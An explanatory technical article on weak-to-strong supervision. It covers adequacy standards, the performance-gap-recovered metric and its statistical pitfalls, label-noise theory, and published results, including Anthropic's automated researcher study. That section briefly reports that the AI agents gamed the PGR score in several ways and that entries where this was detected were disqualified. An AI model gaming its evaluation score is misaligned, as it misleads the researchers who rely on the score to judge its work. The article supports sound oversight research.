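# Criteria for deciding whether a weak model is adequate to supervise a stronger model

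## What it means for a weak model to be an adequate supervisor

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a machine-learning model on labels from a less capable model or a person. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" for an email, "correct" for a proposed answer to a science question, or the best move for a chess position. Ordinary supervised learning relies on labelers who do the task better than the model, so it stops working once the model outperforms the people who check it. If an AI system writes a million lines of complicated code, no human reviewer can reliably tell whether the code is safe to run.

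Developers can respond by strengthening the supervision, for instance by having a model point out flaws to the human judge, or by accepting weak labels and trying to get the stronger model to generalize correctly from them. Ansh compares the two approaches in a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers who accept weak labels have to decide whether a particular weak supervisor is good enough for a particular strong student. "Good enough" has at least four meanings, and in practice a supervisor can meet one without meeting the others.

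### The three training runs

The standard experiment comes from a team at OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A small language model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the future system. Both models arrive pretrained: they have learned to predict text from an enormous collection of it, but nobody has yet trained them on the task at hand. The experiment then fine-tunes them, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of labeled examples. For a task with yes-or-no answers it goes like this:

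1. The researchers split the training data in half and fine-tune the small model on the first half, using clean labels (labels they take to be correct). This model is the weak supervisor. They run it on the second half, and its predictions there become the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune the large model on the second half with the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on clean labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do on this task when nothing is wrong with its labels.

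The split in the first step prevents the small model from labeling its own training examples, where it could partly reproduce answers it had already seen and so seem more capable than it is. The weak labels are usually probabilities, such as 0.8 for "correct", rather than simply "correct" or "incorrect".

All three models are then scored on the same test against clean labels. Most results in this field are calculated from those three scores, especially the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the fraction of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling score that the student closes.

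The experiment therefore uses clean labels everywhere except in the student's own training. Training on them gives the small model the modest competence that a human supervisor would have. The experiment also uses them to compute the ceiling and the test scores, which may not be possible in real use, since nobody can compute a ceiling for tasks that no human can check. Burns and colleagues accept this difference from real use for the sake of measurement.

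The research group EleutherAI repeated this design with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B (0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters). It used only weak labels to decide when to stop training the student. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the same three-part design to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by how much people would like them.

### Why a student can end up ahead of its teacher

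Training pushes the student to reproduce the weak supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues would expect the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly and perform no better. The student can therefore outperform its supervisor only if it fits the labels imperfectly, in a way that improves its answers.

A large model pretrained on a great deal of scientific text already has internal features that help separate right answers from wrong ones. The labels only need to indicate which of the many things the model can compute is wanted, and labels that are right 70% of the time may be accurate enough for that. Similarly, a chemist given a schoolchild's half-wrong answer key would see that the questions ask which substances dissolve in water, and would then give more accurate answers than those in the key.

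EleutherAI puts the same idea in terms of probability. Either the truth or the supervisor's own imperfect habits could explain the weak labels. The habits fit the labels better, since they produced them. But pretraining gives the truth a higher prior probability, which can outweigh the better fit while the data are limited. So more weak labels are not always better, because each additional one is a little more evidence for the supervisor's habits.

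The large model's results could reflect test material, or something close to it, in its pretraining text. Burns and colleagues ran a small check on images, where they could rule out labeled examples in pretraining. They used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise a classifier built on a network pretrained on unlabeled pictures. The student reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with AlexNet's 56.6%.

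Theory mostly supports the pretraining account. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for a simplified model that a pretrained starting point can let the student pass its supervisor, whereas earlier work had shown that learning from a random start fails. In their analysis, the student improves at first and then stalls at a level determined by the supervisor's bias. However, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that restricting the number of weakly labeled examples can by itself let the student pass its supervisor, if the number is large enough for the student to learn the signal but small enough that it doesn't learn the teacher's errors. Prior knowledge is probably the main reason that large language models outdo their supervisors, but it may not be the only possible one.

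### Random errors and predictable errors

How much of the supervisor's error passes to the student depends on the kind of error. With random label noise, any label can be wrong regardless of the input, as when a clerk typing exam results into a computer occasionally hits the wrong key. Other errors are predictable from the input. If a teacher passes every essay longer than three pages, anyone who knows the habit can look at an essay and predict the mistake.

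Random noise is surprisingly mild, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why: it leaves the ranking of candidate rules intact. Suppose chance flips each yes-or-no label with the same probability η, below one half. Take a rule whose true error rate is r. It disagrees with the noisy labels in two cases: when the rule is wrong and the label survived, which happens with probability r(1 − η), and when the rule is right and the label flipped, with probability (1 − r)η. The two add up to

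disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) · r

The better rule always disagrees less with the noisy labels. With a noise rate η of 30%, a rule with 10% true error disagrees with 34% of the labels, and a rule with 20% true error disagrees with 38%. A learner that picks whichever rule fits the labels best will still pick the better one, but it needs more examples to do so because noise has shrunk the gap between the rules from ten points to four.

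The essay teacher is a counterexample to this argument. Suppose the teacher's habit of rewarding length makes 30% of the marks wrong. The correct rule then disagrees with 30% of the labels, while the rule "pass anything over three pages" may disagree with very few. More data only makes the wrong rule look more convincing. The student's only remaining protection is what it brings to the task, such as a head start from pretraining or an inability to represent the teacher's habit. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds on a theory in which a student inherits the components of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

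Actual weak models make mistakes that depend on the content of the example, which the literature calls instance-dependent noise. Burns and colleagues consider such mistakes much harder to deal with than uniform noise. When they built sets of labels with identical error rates but different patterns of error, the students' results varied widely, so a supervisor's error rate alone is not enough to judge whether it is adequate.

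### Four standards that people confuse

An adequacy standard is the result a supervisor must make possible to count as good enough. Evaluators need to state it in advance, because if they choose it after seeing the results, they can find a standard that almost any supervisor meets.

Under the best-known standard, a supervisor is adequate if its student outperforms it. This is the right test of whether weak-to-strong generalization happens at all, but it is a lenient test of adequacy. On a yes-or-no task where guessing gets 50%, a supervisor at 55% passes if its student reaches 60%. Even so, students can fail it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports an example in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, supervised a student on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When training included an added term that rewards confident predictions, the student finished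 with a PGR of −10.76%, meaning it did worse than its supervisor. Plain fine-tuning with the same supervisor on the same task gave a positive PGR. Adequacy therefore depends on the training method as well as the supervisor, so a claim that GPT-2 is an adequate supervisor for BoolQ needs to specify the method.

Someone who wants to use the student will more often need it to reach a fixed level of performance, whether or not it improves on its teacher. For example, a filter for dangerous requests has to catch some stated share of them. The student can fall short of this standard for reasons unrelated to the supervisor. If it would miss the required level even when trained on clean labels, finding better labels of the same kind is unlikely to help.

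Whether a weak supervisor is adequate also depends on what the developer could have achieved without it. One alternative is to prompt the large model with a description of the task, perhaps with a few worked examples, instead of fine-tuning it. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, prompts with five correctly labeled examples were competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. On chess puzzles, fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors made some students perform worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

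The other alternative to weak supervision is a small number of clean labels, and whether weak labels are still worth buying depends on the budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, assumed that a clean label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10, then looked for the best way to spend a given budget. Qwen-1.5 0.5B produced the weak labels, and Llama-3 8B trained on those first and then on the clean ones. With $65, buying only weak labels was best and gave 70% accuracy. With $257, the best mix was 90% weak labels and gave 77%. With $4,097, buying only clean labels was best and gave 87%.

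Weak supervision is less likely to be worthwhile for stronger students, because they need fewer clean examples. In a test on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Mallen and Belrose got 92% accuracy from GPT-4o-mini with about ten clean examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. They found no budget at which weak labels were worth adding. They caution that OpenAI's later training may have made MMLU unusually easy for that model, so the figure should not be taken to represent all tasks. But Li and Cai show mathematically that combining weak supervisors with clean labels can beat every method that uses the clean labels alone. This happens when the clean labels are few relative to the complexity of what the student must learn, and the weak labels together capture most of the signal.

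Under the remaining standard, a weak model is adequate if the student performs close to the strong ceiling, which is the performance it would reach if trained on clean labels. The gap between the two measures how much the label errors reduce the student's performance. Applying this standard requires stating how small the gap must be, and meeting it does not show that the ceiling is high enough to be useful.

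Meeting a hard one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the easier ones. The invented figures below give the percent accuracy of one supervisor and one student on two tasks.

| Standard (all figures invented) | Sorting support emails | Flagging risky contract clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the supervisor | 82 against 70: pass | 87 against 88: fail |
| Reaches the required level | 82, needs 80: pass | 87, needs 90: fail |
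| Beats the best option without the supervisor | 82 against 84 from fifty clean labels: fail | 87 against 75 from prompting: pass |
| Comes within 3 points of the ceiling | 82, ceiling 92: fail | 87, ceiling 89: pass |

On the emails, the student scored twelve points higher than its teacher, but fifty clean labels would have produced a better student. On the contracts, the student scored lower than its teacher, but perfect labels would have added only two points. The required score of 90 is above the ceiling, so the developer needs a better student or a better training method, and changing the supervisor would not be enough. Li and Cai similarly prove, for a class of simple students, that none of the following implies another: beating one's own supervision, beating the best single supervisor, and matching the student trained on clean labels.

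### Judging before training and after it

A standard defines which result counts. A criterion is the measurement used to predict or check that result, and it can be applied at different times.

Before training the student, a developer can examine the supervisor alone, typically by estimating its error rate on a small set of clean labels. To decide whether that rate is acceptable, the developer needs an error tolerance, which is the highest label error rate at which a given student, trained in a given way on a given amount of data, still meets the stated standard. A developer can also examine the pair, for example by checking whether the supervisor and the not-yet-trained student make errors on the same examples. Both approaches take little enough work to apply to a dozen candidate supervisors. However, both only predict the result of training, and the predictions are usually based on earlier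 training runs with other models or tasks.

After training, the developer can judge the supervisor by examining the student. If clean labels are available, the developer can measure the student's accuracy directly; otherwise, the developer has to use indirect signs such as agreement (the share of examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer) or misfit (how much the student's predictions still differ from the weak labels it trained on). This approach requires a training run for every candidate supervisor, and the indirect signs need interpretation, since a student can depart from its labels by correcting them or by making new mistakes. EleutherAI, whose results varied strongly between datasets, concluded that even when a student generalizes in the right direction, someone has to verify it with a signal more reliable than the ordinary human supervision that made weak labels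 necessary.

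## How much of the performance gap the student recovers

The usual way to judge a supervisor after training is to calculate the PGR from the three scores of the standard experiment. Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, and researchers still use it. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) calls it a commonly adopted criterion, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the same formula:

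PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the number of points the student gained over its supervisor, divided by the number it would have gained with clean labels. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means it did as well as a copy trained on clean labels. PGR is negative if the student did worse than its supervisor.

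In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, for example, AlexNet supplied labels for 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into categories. The two students were built on the pretrained networks ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8. The researchers tested every model on another 10,000 photographs.

| Student's network | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Points gained | Points available | PGR |
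|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 18.3 | 41.5% |

ViT-B/8 is the more accurate student, even though its PGR is lower. It gained almost twice as many points from the same supervisor, but its PGR is lower because it had far more to gain. Anyone who only needed a good image classifier would choose it.

### What PGR can and cannot rank

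The same thing can happen when the supervisor changes but the student doesn't, which is the comparison that matters for choosing a supervisor. Suppose a company wants a model to sort complaints into urgent and not urgent. Its large model would reach 90% with clean labels, and it has two small models that could supply weak labels. All the figures are invented.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
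| Supervisor's accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Student's accuracy | 78% | 84% |
| Strong ceiling | 90% | 90% |
| PGR | 18/30 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% |

Supervisor B is the better choice, since its student makes 16 mistakes per hundred complaints instead of 22. But supervisor A has the higher PGR. If the company had required a PGR of at least 50%, it would have accepted A and rejected B.

Rearranging the formula explains why:

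ceiling − student = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor)

The left side is the performance the company loses by using weak labels. It depends on both the PGR and how far the supervisor is from the ceiling, because PGR measures progress from a starting point that is lower when the supervisor is worse. With supervisor A, the student fails to recover 40% of a 30-point gap, which is 12 points. With supervisor B, it fails to recover 60% of a 10-point gap, which is 6 points.

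A developer can therefore use PGR to rank training methods when the supervisor, student and task are fixed. The supervisor's score and the ceiling are then constant, so the method with the highest PGR also produces the most accurate student, as long as the ceiling is above the supervisor's score. PGR can't be used to rank different supervisors for the same student or different students of the same supervisor, so for those choices the developer has to compare the students' own scores.

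This problem also appears in published results. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, trained Llama3-8B on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When Llama2-7B supplied the answers, the student reached 7.1% and the PGR was 0.192. When Mistral-7B supplied them, the student reached 9.2% and the PGR was −2.432. Judged by PGR, Mistral was a much worse supervisor than Llama2, yet its student solved more problems. Mistral still wasn't worth using as a supervisor, because it solved 11.6% of the problems on its own, more than its student did.

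In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) also compared several supervisors of one student on math problems. They concluded that the variation in PGR between weak models gave no meaningful insights.

A positive PGR is enough to establish only one of the four adequacy standards, that the student outperforms its supervisor. Whether the student comes close enough to the ceiling also depends on the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A PGR of 90% leaves the student 4 points short if the gap was 40 points, while a PGR of 50% leaves it only 2 points short if the gap was 4. Checking whether the student reaches a required level of performance requires knowing its score.

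PGR also doesn't measure what the developer could have done without the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds the outperforming ratio, which compares the weakly trained student with a copy of the same strong model trained directly on the few clean labels available. It compares their excess risk, which is roughly the error beyond the lowest error attainable. If the ratio is below 1, which can happen even when PGR is 80%, training directly on the clean labels gives a better model and takes less computation.

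### Why small gaps make PGR unreliable

A test is a sample of questions, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy of p on n questions, the typical size of this chance difference (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions it comes to about 1.3 percentage points. That is harmless for most purposes, but PGR divides it by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Here are two invented cases with the same student score and the same PGR:

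| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR if the student scores one standard error lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 70% | 80% | 90% | 50% | 44% to 56% |
| Narrow gap | 79% | 80% | 81% | 50% | −13% to 113% |

With the narrow gap, ordinary luck can make the student seem to score below its teacher or above its ceiling. The teacher's and ceiling's scores also contain errors. Giving all three models the same test cancels some of the error, because a batch of easy questions raises all three scores, and adding the same amount to each leaves PGR unchanged. But the same questions aren't equally easy for all three models, so much of the error usually remains.

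Even the ImageNet test, with 10,000 photographs, has this problem. The standard error of each student's accuracy is about half a point, which corresponds to about 7 points of PGR for ResNet-50, whose gap was 7.1 points, and less than 3 for ViT-B/8. In the GSM8K example from Guo and Yang, Mistral scored 11.6% and the ceiling was 12.6%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error at that level would be about 1 point, as large as the gap itself. The PGR of −2.432 shows that the student scored below its supervisor, but the size of the number means very little.

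PGR can be meaningless when the strong model has no lead over the weak one. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, Guo and Yang found that the weak model, Mistral-7B, scored 89.4%, while Llama3-8B scored 89.1% with clean labels, which set the ceiling. The student trained on Mistral's labels scored 86.6%, worse than both, but its PGR would be about +9 because the formula divides one negative number by another. A better training method raised the student to 90.0%, above both, but its PGR would be −2. Guo and Yang declare PGR invalid in such cases and leave the entries blank.

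EleutherAI dealt with a similar problem by leaving datasets out. Four of its 25 datasets were uninformative because the supervisor, student and ceiling all had a ROC AUC above 0.999. ROC AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A PGR calculated from ROC AUC can differ from one calculated from accuracy, even for the same three models, so it is risky to compare PGR values across papers that use different metrics.

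Small gaps also distort the average performance gap recovered (PGR). One task with a gap of half a point can contribute a PGR of −300% and outweigh a dozen ordinary tasks. Burns and colleagues report medians for their language tasks, which reduces the effect of such outliers. A developer comparing supervisors could also ignore PGR wherever the gap is only a few standard errors.

### The ceiling can move

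The "strong ceiling" is the score of one model after one particular kind of training, and a student can exceed it. Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-70b, a model with 70 billion parameters, on math solutions written by much smaller models. At first they kept only the solutions whose final answer matched the large model's own, and later they trained the large model to prefer its own confident solutions to the weak model's apparent mistakes. On the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, the student outperformed the copy trained on the official solutions, which puts PGR above 1.

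A change in the training method can also raise the ceiling. For reward models, Burns and colleagues added a step before training on the weak labels. They trained the large model to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without showing it which responses people had preferred. This step improved both the student and the ceiling model, the copy trained on clean labels, so they used it for both and calculated PGR against the higher ceiling. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The improvement would have looked larger against the old ceiling, because part of it had nothing to do with weak supervision. A report of PGR should therefore describe how the researchers trained both the student and the ceiling model.

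### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues ran the standard experiment with many pairs of supervisors and students. All were base versions of models related to GPT-4, with no further training as assistants. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. There were three kinds of task:

- The 22 language tasks covered ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. The researchers turned each one into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of both answers, so guessing would get 50%.
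- In the chess puzzles, the model had to name the best move in a position. The supervisor's labels were single moves rather than probabilities. Supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, and the test had 5,000.
- In reward modeling, the model had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred. The comparisons came from the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

With ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels, PGR was positive almost everywhere, but its size depended heavily on the task.

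| Task | Weaker results | Better results | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors | Often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors | Above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10% | Almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

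In an often-quoted result from the paper's introduction, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. The results section gives a median of only about 25% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor, and nearly 80% with an added training term that rewards confident predictions.

Language and chess show opposite trends, which makes it hard to set a general rule for how large the difference between supervisor and student may be. On language tasks, larger students made better use of the same supervisor, but on chess puzzles they recovered a smaller share of the gap. This is partly because, with the smallest chess supervisors, students of every size reached about the same accuracy. A larger student has a higher ceiling, so if it learns no more from the labels, it recovers a smaller share of the gap. A developer who only needs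 a fixed level of chess performance would therefore neither lose nor gain by choosing the larger student, although Burns and colleagues also saw hints that larger students might do worse in absolute terms.

They tried to avoid the problem in chess by narrowing the gap between each supervisor and its student. The weakest model labeled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labeled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept improving with student size. In early trials, the method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. This fits the table, since narrowing the gap should help most where large gaps do the most harm.

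It is less clear why reward modeling went so badly, and Burns and colleagues list this among their open questions. The result matters because reward models are used to train chatbots, which makes this the closest of the three tasks to the practical use of weak supervision. Someone who had tested a supervisor only on the language tasks would have greatly overestimated how well it would work for reward modeling.

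### Stopping the training at the best moment

PGR also depends on when training ends. Burns and colleagues tracked students' accuracy during training and found that, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, accuracy often rose and then fell. The student was learning the supervisor's mistakes as a general pattern. It wasn't memorizing repeated examples, as in the familiar kind of overfitting, since its accuracy began to fall well before it had seen every example once.

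An obvious remedy is to stop training when the student's performance peaks. To find out how much this could help, the researchers checked the student against clean labels throughout training and took its best score. They call this cheating because clean labels wouldn't be available in real use.

| Task | Stopping on clean labels compared with | Increase in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | The end of training | About 15 points |
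| Language tasks | Stopping on weak labels | About 10 points |
| Reward modeling | The end of training | About 5 points |

Scores obtained in this way are optimistic for two reasons. First, they depend on information that the developer is supposed to lack, and a developer with enough clean labels to find the peak could consider training on them instead. Second, picking the highest score favors versions that got lucky on the test. If a researcher tests ten versions of a student that are all equally good, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors above their true accuracy, if the errors are independent. On a test of 1,000 questions with accuracy around 80%, that is almost 2 points of accuracy, or 10 points of PGR if the gap is 20 points. Successive versions of one student make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their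 best scores may be slightly too high for this reason.

Their main results don't have this flaw. On language tasks they used the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training, and on chess and reward modeling they didn't stop early at all. But the most encouraging reward-modeling figure, a PGR of about 30% to 40%, comes from combining the extra text-prediction step with stopping on clean labels. The ordinary figure of about 10% is a better guide to what weak labels alone would give.

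The developer could avoid selecting for lucky test scores by using clean labels from outside the final test set to decide when to stop training, but would still have to count those labels as part of what weak supervision requires. The stopping rule also has to be the same for every supervisor in the comparison, because a change of rule alone can shift PGR by 15 points, even with identical labels.

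### Results with other models and tasks

EleutherAI provides the most direct support for the 2023 language results. In its experiments with Qwen and Llama models, PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a measurable gap. EleutherAI used only weak labels to decide when to stop training, so the result doesn't depend on the cheating just described. However, Burns and colleagues had already used most of its datasets, so the result confirms the finding for other models more than for other tasks.

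Guo and Yang got less favorable results. They tried four pairs of models on four datasets, having the student write out its answer instead of choosing between two labels. With ordinary fine-tuning, the student did worse than its supervisor in seven of the sixteen combinations. These included all four pairs on a dataset of everyday moral judgments from the ETHICS collection. In one pair, the supervisor, Llama2-7B, was 79.0% accurate on that dataset, and the student, Llama3-8B, only 60.5%.

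They then asked the supervisor each question in several versions, for instance with the answer choices reordered, and trained the student only on the half of the questions that the supervisor answered most consistently. The student from the last example now reached 80.9%, and its PGR rose from −2.443 to 0.255. The supervisor was the same model in both cases, so here too its adequacy depended on the training method.

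Multi-step reasoning tasks also seem to be harder. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on all of the weak model's solutions, which works for classification, falls short on math problems. When the small model Gemma-2b supervised Llama2-70b on GSM8K, training only on selected solutions gave an accuracy almost 27 points higher than training on all of them. A solution can go wrong in many places, and a student that imitates its supervisor's reasoning also learns the errors in it.

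PGR can also fall when the supervisor labels examples unlike its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested this with ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet whose pictures have defects such as blur or noise. For 11 of 19 kinds of defect, the student did worse than the supervisor. This seriously limits a test done before deployment, because the supervisor may later have to label examples unlike those in the test.

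*Discrepancies are Virtue* assumes that a student's error usually lies between its supervisor's and the ceiling's, so that the performance gap recovered (PGR) falls between 0 and 1. This assumption fits the results of Burns and colleagues and of EleutherAI, but it is a poor one for a new task, output format or kind of data.

### Anthropic's automated study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents searched for better training methods and reached a PGR close to 1. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose weak-to-strong training for the experiment partly because PGR gives every idea a single objective score, so agents can test their ideas without waiting for a person to judge them.

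The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Wen and colleagues wanted a supervisor that did better than guessing but left a substantial performance gap. A substantial gap also makes PGR more stable, because PGR divides by it. They prepared three datasets, all with yes-or-no answers. The tasks were to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, to judge whether a proposed answer to a math problem was correct, and to judge whether a piece of code was correct. Each dataset had one test on familiar material and one on less familiar material. The less familiar test used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions for math, and harder programming problems for code.

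Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. On the chat data, the best of these reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Then nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each ran its own experiments but could share results and code with the others. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents had a method with a PGR of 0.97. The whole search cost about $18,000.

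Several of their methods estimate which weak labels to trust:

- One method (PGR 0.68) starts with the half of the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, and only then trains on the full set.
- Another (0.78) estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using the supervisor's confidence and the untrained student's own opinion. It corrects the labels accordingly, trains the student on them, and uses the trained student to correct them again.
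- A third (0.93) looks inside the student for a pattern that separates better from worse responses, which it can find without any labels. The weak labels then help to decide which side of the pattern means "better", and they provide a first round of training. After that, the method adjusts the student to give confident answers that don't depend on which response comes first.

All of these methods used the same supervisor and the same student. Before the agents' search, a developer would have concluded that a student trained by this small supervisor could recover at most about a quarter of the gap on chat data. But much of the shortfall was due to the training methods. A low PGR therefore doesn't prove that a supervisor is inadequate, since a better method may exist.

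A high PGR can mislead in the other direction, because the best methods rely heavily on the student's existing knowledge and PGR doesn't measure how much the supervisor's labels contributed. A developer could check this by rerunning the method with labels from a worse supervisor. If the student's score hardly changed, little of its improvement would be due to the first supervisor.

The figure of 0.97 is probably too high as well. The agents could not see the clean test labels, but they could submit predictions and receive a PGR as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, used to choose between methods. Choosing this way favors lucky results, as early stopping on clean labels does, but with many more attempts. The agents also gamed the score in several ways, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected this.

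A fairer test is whether the methods work on data that played no part in the search. The researchers applied two of the most successful ones to the math and code datasets. They allowed themselves to adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not to change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, gives the results:

| Method | Chat preference | Math | Code |
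|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | (not given) | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

On code, the best method still had about twice the PGR of the methods the researchers had tuned by hand. The second-best method failed on code because it depends on the student's answers before any training, which were much weaker for code than for math. Nobody could have predicted this failure from the method's result on chat data alone.

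Finally, Wen and colleagues tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system and data about which responses people find helpful. The score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had vanished in production. That goes a little too far, because the method in question was the label-correcting one with a PGR of 0.78, and the researchers report no production trial of the method that reached 0.97. (Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the most effective one, which doesn't match the detailed account.)

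The researchers attribute the failure to the larger model's initial opinions about which response was better, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. Anthropic has since moved on to other measures. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a later project, building on this experiment, in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures. For the label-correcting method, the one trial on a production model is still a reason not to assume that a PGR measured on a small pair of models will hold for a large pair.

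## How much label error one student tolerates

A developer with many candidate supervisors could measure the student's error tolerance once and compare each candidate's error rate to it, instead of training a student on each candidate's labels.

### From a curve to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the student, the training recipe, the number of training examples and the adequacy standard.
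2. Take that number of examples with clean labels and make several copies of the set. Replace a growing share of the labels with wrong ones, chosen at random: none in the first copy, 10% in the next, then 20%, and so on.
3. Train a fresh student on each copy and score it against clean test labels.
4. Plot the scores against the error rates and read off the highest rate at which the student meets the standard.
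5. Estimate each candidate supervisor's error rate and accept those at or below that rate.

Take the invented company from the previous section that sorts complaints by urgency. Its supervisor A is wrong 40% of the time and supervisor B 20%. Suppose the company needs 85% accuracy and measures this curve, also invented:

| Labels corrupted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy | 90% | 89% | 87% | 83% | 74% |

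The student passes at 20% label error and fails at 30%, so the company accepts B and rejects A. But the student trained on B's labels reached only 84%, below the requirement. The curve predicted 87% because it was based on random errors, and B's errors were not random.

The threshold depends on several assumptions:

- The supervisor's errors do no more harm than random errors at the same rate. Since real supervisors' errors are not random, this is the assumption most likely to fail.
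- The student, the recipe and the number of examples stay the same once the supervisor takes over the labeling. A tolerance measured on one model may not hold for another.
- The clean labels are right and the corrupted ones are wrong.
- The supervisor's labels have the same form as the corrupted ones. The procedure swaps one definite answer for another, whereas weak labels are usually probabilities.
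- Both answers are reasonably common. If 2% of requests are dangerous, a supervisor that labels every request safe has an error rate of only 2%, and its labels are useless.
- Performance falls steadily as errors increase, and repeated runs give similar scores. Otherwise the curve may cross the required level by luck, or more than once.
- The developer knows the supervisor's error rate on the examples it will label. Estimating that rate takes clean labels too.

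The second step is also hard to carry out, because drawing the curve requires clean labels for as many examples as the supervisor will later label. A developer who had those labels could train the student on them and would not need the supervisor. In practice, the curve therefore has to come from another source, such as an older task with plenty of clean labels. Drawing it also takes about five training runs, or fifteen if each is done three times. With only three candidate supervisors, it is less work to train a student on each one's labels and compare the students.

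### Why random errors do so little harm

Suppose 1,000 complaints all report a gas leak, and random error flips 30% of their labels. About 700 are still correctly labeled "urgent". A student that treats the complaints alike has to give them all the same answer, and "urgent" fits the labels best. To reproduce the errors, it would have to memorize which complaints were mislabeled. For yes-or-no questions, this works at any flip rate η below one half, because the correct answer remains the more likely label.

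The student does need more examples. As explained earlier, random flips shrink the difference between a good rule and a bad one by a factor of 1 − 2η, which is 0.4 at η = 30%. Chance variation in how well a rule fits the labels shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. To make a gap that is 2.5 times smaller stand out as clearly as before, the student needs 2.5² = 6.25 times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)²:

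| Share of labels flipped (η) | Labels needed for each clean label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

Diochnos gives the full version of this result, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved in the 1980s. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite number H of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and always picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Its true error will be below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of labels is at least

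2 · ln(2H/δ) / (ε² · (1 − 2η)²)

This number is more than enough, and Laird later proved that a smaller one is sufficient. The factor for noise is harder to avoid. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that even a learner given quantum states instead of ordinary examples needs a number of them that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². Measuring such a state produces an ordinary noisy example, so the same limit applies to ordinary learners.

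Tolerance therefore depends on the amount of data. If the student would need m clean labels to meet the standard and has N noisy ones, rearranging the rule gives the highest flip rate it can tolerate:

η = ½ · (1 − √(m/N))

For a task that takes 1,000 clean labels, this works out as follows:

| Noisy labels available | Error tolerance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 15% |
| 4,000 | 25% |
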